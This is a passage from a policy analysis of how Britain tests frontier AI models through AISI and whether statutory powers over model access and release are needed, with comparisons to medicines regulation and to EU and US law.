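Voluntary access has nevertheless produced important results. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from the public for fear it could find and exploit security flaws in global networks. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing. AISI published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely. Mythos was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

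On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to AISI. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays the Financial Times's finding that no company had released a major model this way before, and that comparable American organisations did get access. Anthropic gave no public explanation. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI still worked closely with companies "including Anthropic" and had just tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

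Later that month it emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the American government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes an official's explanation to Politico: "Because they’re American companies". Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that the request covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies had launched on 22 September.

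The White House reversed its position within weeks. On 11 October The Telegraph reported that American developers could again share unreleased models with AISI, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) credits lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, and names the developers as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic seems to have resumed testing with AISI soon afterwards, since its November system card for Mythos 5.2 has a section on AISI's work, according to the contents of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

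Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 in September a "worrying precedent", partly because AISI has more capacity than its American counterpart. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, concluded from the episode that any British strategy relying on AISI for more than two years was "unserious", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset.

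The institute was right that voluntary access was fragile. It had blamed the companies, but much of the pressure in 2026 came from their own government. Either the companies or that government can now withdraw AISI's early access.

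## The legal powers the institute wanted

AISI's early access to models was fragile because no British law guaranteed it. In *Safety first?*, the Ada Lovelace Institute therefore proposed making AISI part of a regulatory system with statutory powers. AISI and other regulators would be able to compel companies to hand over their models, training data and documentation, including estimates of the energy and water they used. They would also be able to block the release of a model or product that appeared too unsafe, or take it off the market. The institute's example of such a product was voice cloning, which criminals were already using for fraud.

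AISI would work with sectoral regulators, such as those for medicines and finance, to test AI products in the settings where people use them. The institute called this the task "furthest from AISI's existing comfort zone". It noted that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year, and that regulating AI might cost more because of the skills and computing power it requires. Levies on companies could help pay for this, as they do in pharmaceuticals and finance. Britain could make access to models a condition of operating in a market of nearly 70 million people, but the institute also wanted the rules to align with those of the United States and the EU.

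### Three kinds of power

The proposal combines three kinds of power:

- A power to obtain information lets a regulator demand a model, its training data or its test results.
- A power to impose conditions lets a regulator order further tests or extra safeguards. In its strongest form, the regulator can block a release or withdraw a product, but the company may sell the model until the regulator acts.
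- Pre-market approval reverses that default, so the company must wait until the regulator says yes.

The Ada Lovelace Institute asked for powers to block models that "appear too unsafe", but also wrote that testing is only meaningful with "pre-market approval powers underpinned by statute". The difference between these powers matters most when test results are ambiguous or the regulator is short of staff. In those cases, a model that needs approval stays off the market, while one that the regulator can only block goes on sale.

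The institute later changed its mind about who should hold the powers. In July 2026 it called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access, set conditions for release and intervene when it identified harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). A regulator could set conditions for release without having to approve every model.

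### The comparison with medicines

The institute's case for approval powers relies heavily on medicines:

1. A drug company must show a regulator that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it.
2. Companies help to design the trials, but the regulator decides whether the medicine goes on sale.
3. That final decision gives the regulator the leverage to set and enforce standards.
4. AI developers resemble drug companies in the ways that matter, so a regulator needs the same final decision over AI.

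The first three steps are sound, but the fourth is weaker. A regulator approves a drug for a stated use, usually a particular condition, dose and group of patients, and can weigh the benefit to those patients against the side effects. A general-purpose model has no single use, so the regulator has no single benefit to weigh. The institute recognised this difference, pointing out in the same post that regulators can predict how people will use drugs and engines. *Under the radar?* also notes that AI tests lack the theory behind medical ones. The institute therefore compared AI to medicines to argue for approval powers, while its argument that current tests fall short relied on the differences between them.

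The comparison with drug approval works better for products than for models. A regulator could approve a tool for reading one type of scan much as it approves a drug, and the institute wanted sectoral regulators to do this kind of work. Severe risks are harder to regulate this way because they come from a model's general abilities. A regulator could still ask a narrow question, such as whether a model gives a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon, but it would struggle to weigh the answer against everything else the model does.

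In one respect, AI needs control before release more than medicines do. A company can recall a bad batch of a drug but not an open-weight model, because anyone can download and copy the model's weights. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists weak safeguards for such "irreversible release" as one of ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety.

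British drug regulation began with a voluntary scheme. After the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, the government set up a Committee on Safety of Drugs in 1963. The industry's trade bodies promised their members would not market a new drug against the committee's advice, and the Medicines Act followed in 1968. So a voluntary scheme can include something close to approval, but only if companies agree to accept an outside body's decision, which they did not do at Seoul.

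### Weak tests and strong powers

The main difficulty with the proposal is that, according to the institute's own research, evaluations cannot yet establish that a model is safe. The institute's *Under the radar?* ranked three ways for governments to use evaluations, starting with the most viable at present: exploring risks in general, investigating a particular model or company, and licensing models before release. Pre-market approval is a form of licensing, so the institute was asking for the power that current evaluations support least.

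The institute answered that the powers would help produce better tests. Regulators in other sectors can insist on good evidence because they can refuse approval. The institute argued that AI regulators with the same power could make sure that evaluation methods developed in the public interest.

American drug law offers some support for this. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove through well-controlled studies that new drugs worked, and such studies became routine. But medical researchers had been running randomised trials since the 1940s, so the law spread an existing method. Nobody yet has a method for showing that a general-purpose model is safe, and a statute cannot supply one. It could, however, change which tests companies pay for, how much they disclose and whether a bad result has consequences. The institute had complained about all three.

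The answer is more convincing for a power to block models than for a power to approve them. A test that finds a dangerous ability gives a regulator a reason to stop the model, but approval requires some assurance that no such ability exists. A regulator would have to refuse almost every model or approve models it could not vouch for, and those approvals would give weak tests official backing. The institute's ranking points towards introducing the powers in stages. Access would come first, because investigation is already fairly viable, and approval would cover only risks that testers have learned to measure.

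### What *New rules?* adds

Smakman and Davies drew on case studies of medicines, finance and climate policy, each based on dozens of expert interviews. They acknowledged that these areas "do not map neatly" onto AI regulation. They found that Britain's older regulatory systems had developed gradually in response to growing harm. They concluded that the government could give AI regulators powers now and refine their work as evidence came in.

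Smakman and Davies wanted regulators to have secure resources, a basis in statute and a clear focus on safety. Governments often tell regulators to promote innovation or growth as well, but evidence from other sectors suggested that this can compromise safety without much public benefit. Smakman and Davies also wanted other independent institutions, academics and civil society groups to hold regulators to account. They concluded that voluntary initiatives are no substitute for public oversight, and that regulators and independent bodies should lead the development of tests because companies have a conflict of interest.

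They also recommended monitoring after release, since an AI system's behaviour can change with new data or in a new setting. Monitoring partly makes up for weak tests, because a regulator that can withdraw a product can correct a wrong first decision. But some of the older sectors have monitored products poorly, partly for lack of resources. Smakman and Davies also suggested an ombudsman to help people who have suffered harm.

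The three case studies are a good guide to how regulators succeed or fail. Because they all come from areas where Britain chose to regulate, they are weak evidence on whether regulation works better than voluntary rules.

### Innovation, expertise and jurisdiction

Critics argue that such powers would slow the arrival of useful AI. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites a finding by the Centre for the Governance of AI that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Smith blames regulatory friction, but Britain has no law on frontier AI, so other rules or commercial choices must explain its delays. Smith argues more persuasively that defenders need the newest models to find and fix software flaws as quickly as attackers can exploit them. The Commons committee responds to the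 general objection about delay by arguing that people will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it. This does not address the security argument, although a regulator could let defenders use a model before the public does.

Another objection, raised in the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, is that developers know much more than governments, which complicates enforcement. This is less of a problem in Britain than it was in early 2024. The AI Security Institute (AISI) website lists more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. But £66 million is only about two-thirds of the minimum the Ada Lovelace Institute gave for a regulator, and AISI, unlike a regulator,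 does not have to inspect companies or defend its decisions in court.

The most serious objection is that British jurisdiction is limited. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, argued on 6 December 2026 that no country could pass such a law on its own, and that Britain might lose access to frontier models if it tried (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’*). Officials also fear that AISI could lose its early access if a new regulator were created. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

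Britain can also lose access without passing any law. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ruled that Anthropic needed a licence to give foreigners access to its two strongest models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone until the department lifted the controls on 1 July, according to a University of Surrey press release. A week later, researchers told MPs that Britain could not rely on continued access to the most advanced systems, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). This weakens both the argument that a voluntary approach protects access and the institute's claim about leverage, because a market of 70 million gives Britain little influence when the American government makes the decision.

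A British ban would stop only British sales. That would protect people from a discriminatory recruitment tool, but not from an attacker abroad who used a banned model against a British hospital. For severe risks, the power to obtain information may therefore be more useful to Britain than the power to block a model, because knowing early what a model can do gives defenders time to prepare.

### A worked case

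Suppose a large American developer has set a threshold at the point where a model meaningfully helps novices make a biological weapon. Its new model exceeds the threshold in testing. A rival has just launched a similar model, and the developer wants to release its own within two weeks.

Under the Seoul commitments, the developer has promised not to release the model unless safeguards bring the remaining risk below the threshold. But the developer judges the risk itself, and it can revise the threshold if it publishes its reasons. If it breaks the promise, it faces criticism but no penalty.

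Under the institute's proposal, AISI could demand the model and the test results. If releases needed AISI's approval, the developer could not release the model in Britain until AISI was satisfied, however long that took. If AISI could only block a release, it would have to act within the fortnight, but the failed test would give it a strong reason to. In both cases the developer could still release the model in the United States.

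California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a developer's framework rules out releasing a model, releasing it would break the law, and the state's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The developer may change the framework first, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must also publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks by the time it releases the model, and must not make materially false statements about those risks. SB 53 therefore makes commitments like those made in Seoul enforceable, but it doesn't let officials delay a release to examine the model.

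### The law by December 2026

| Jurisdiction | Obtain information | Impose conditions | Pre-market approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU (AI Act) | Yes, including access to models | Yes, up to withdrawal | No |
| California (SB 53) | Companies must publish and report, but need not give access to models | No | No |
| New York (RAISE Act, from January 2027) | Similar to California | No | No |
| US federal government | Voluntary preview | No general power | Only for foreign users, through export licences in June 2026 |
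| Britain | Proposed, for cyber security | Proposed, for cyber security | No |

The EU has come closest to what the institute wanted. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents and access to a model, require safeguards, have a model restricted or withdrawn, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers do not need the Commission's permission to release a model.

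New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53, with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents and penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The legislature's original version would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban, which was the provision closest to the institute's proposal.

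At federal level, a June 2026 executive order sets up a "voluntary" preview that gives the American government access to certain models before any other trusted partner. A classified threshold determines which models it covers, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Ten days after the order, the government imposed the export controls on Anthropic. This gave it something like approval power over foreign access for a few weeks, without an AI safety law or the independent regulator that Smakman and Davies recommended. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before release. None had become law by 4 December.

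In Britain, the Labour government that took office in July 2024 promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models. It had not begun consulting on a bill by August 2025, when the institute set five tests for such a law. Three of the tests concern who decides what "safe AI" means, how the government could know whether a system is safe to deploy, and what powers regulators would have to intervene, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025). These match the institute's concerns about the Seoul commitments, testing and statutory powers.

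More than a year later, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) called this an overstatement. Even if he were right, the restriction would not apply to models trained abroad.

The government has moved further on cyber security. On 19 October 2026 it tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, meant to help the government understand and prevent AI-related incidents. Consultation and secondary legislation would follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith, who opposes the amendment, thinks it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and punish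 those that refuse. It could apply to a developer whose model an energy company or data centre relies on. If Smith is right, the amendment would grant the first kind of power and part of the second, but only for cyber risks.

The Commons committee's November report lists the lack of powers to obtain models and to halt deployment among ten gaps, and concludes that a government accountable to Parliament must decide what risk is acceptable. The head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, has also called for testing before release to become the norm. Constantin reports that Reynolds, in his December interview, rejected a legal duty to test before release as counter-productive.
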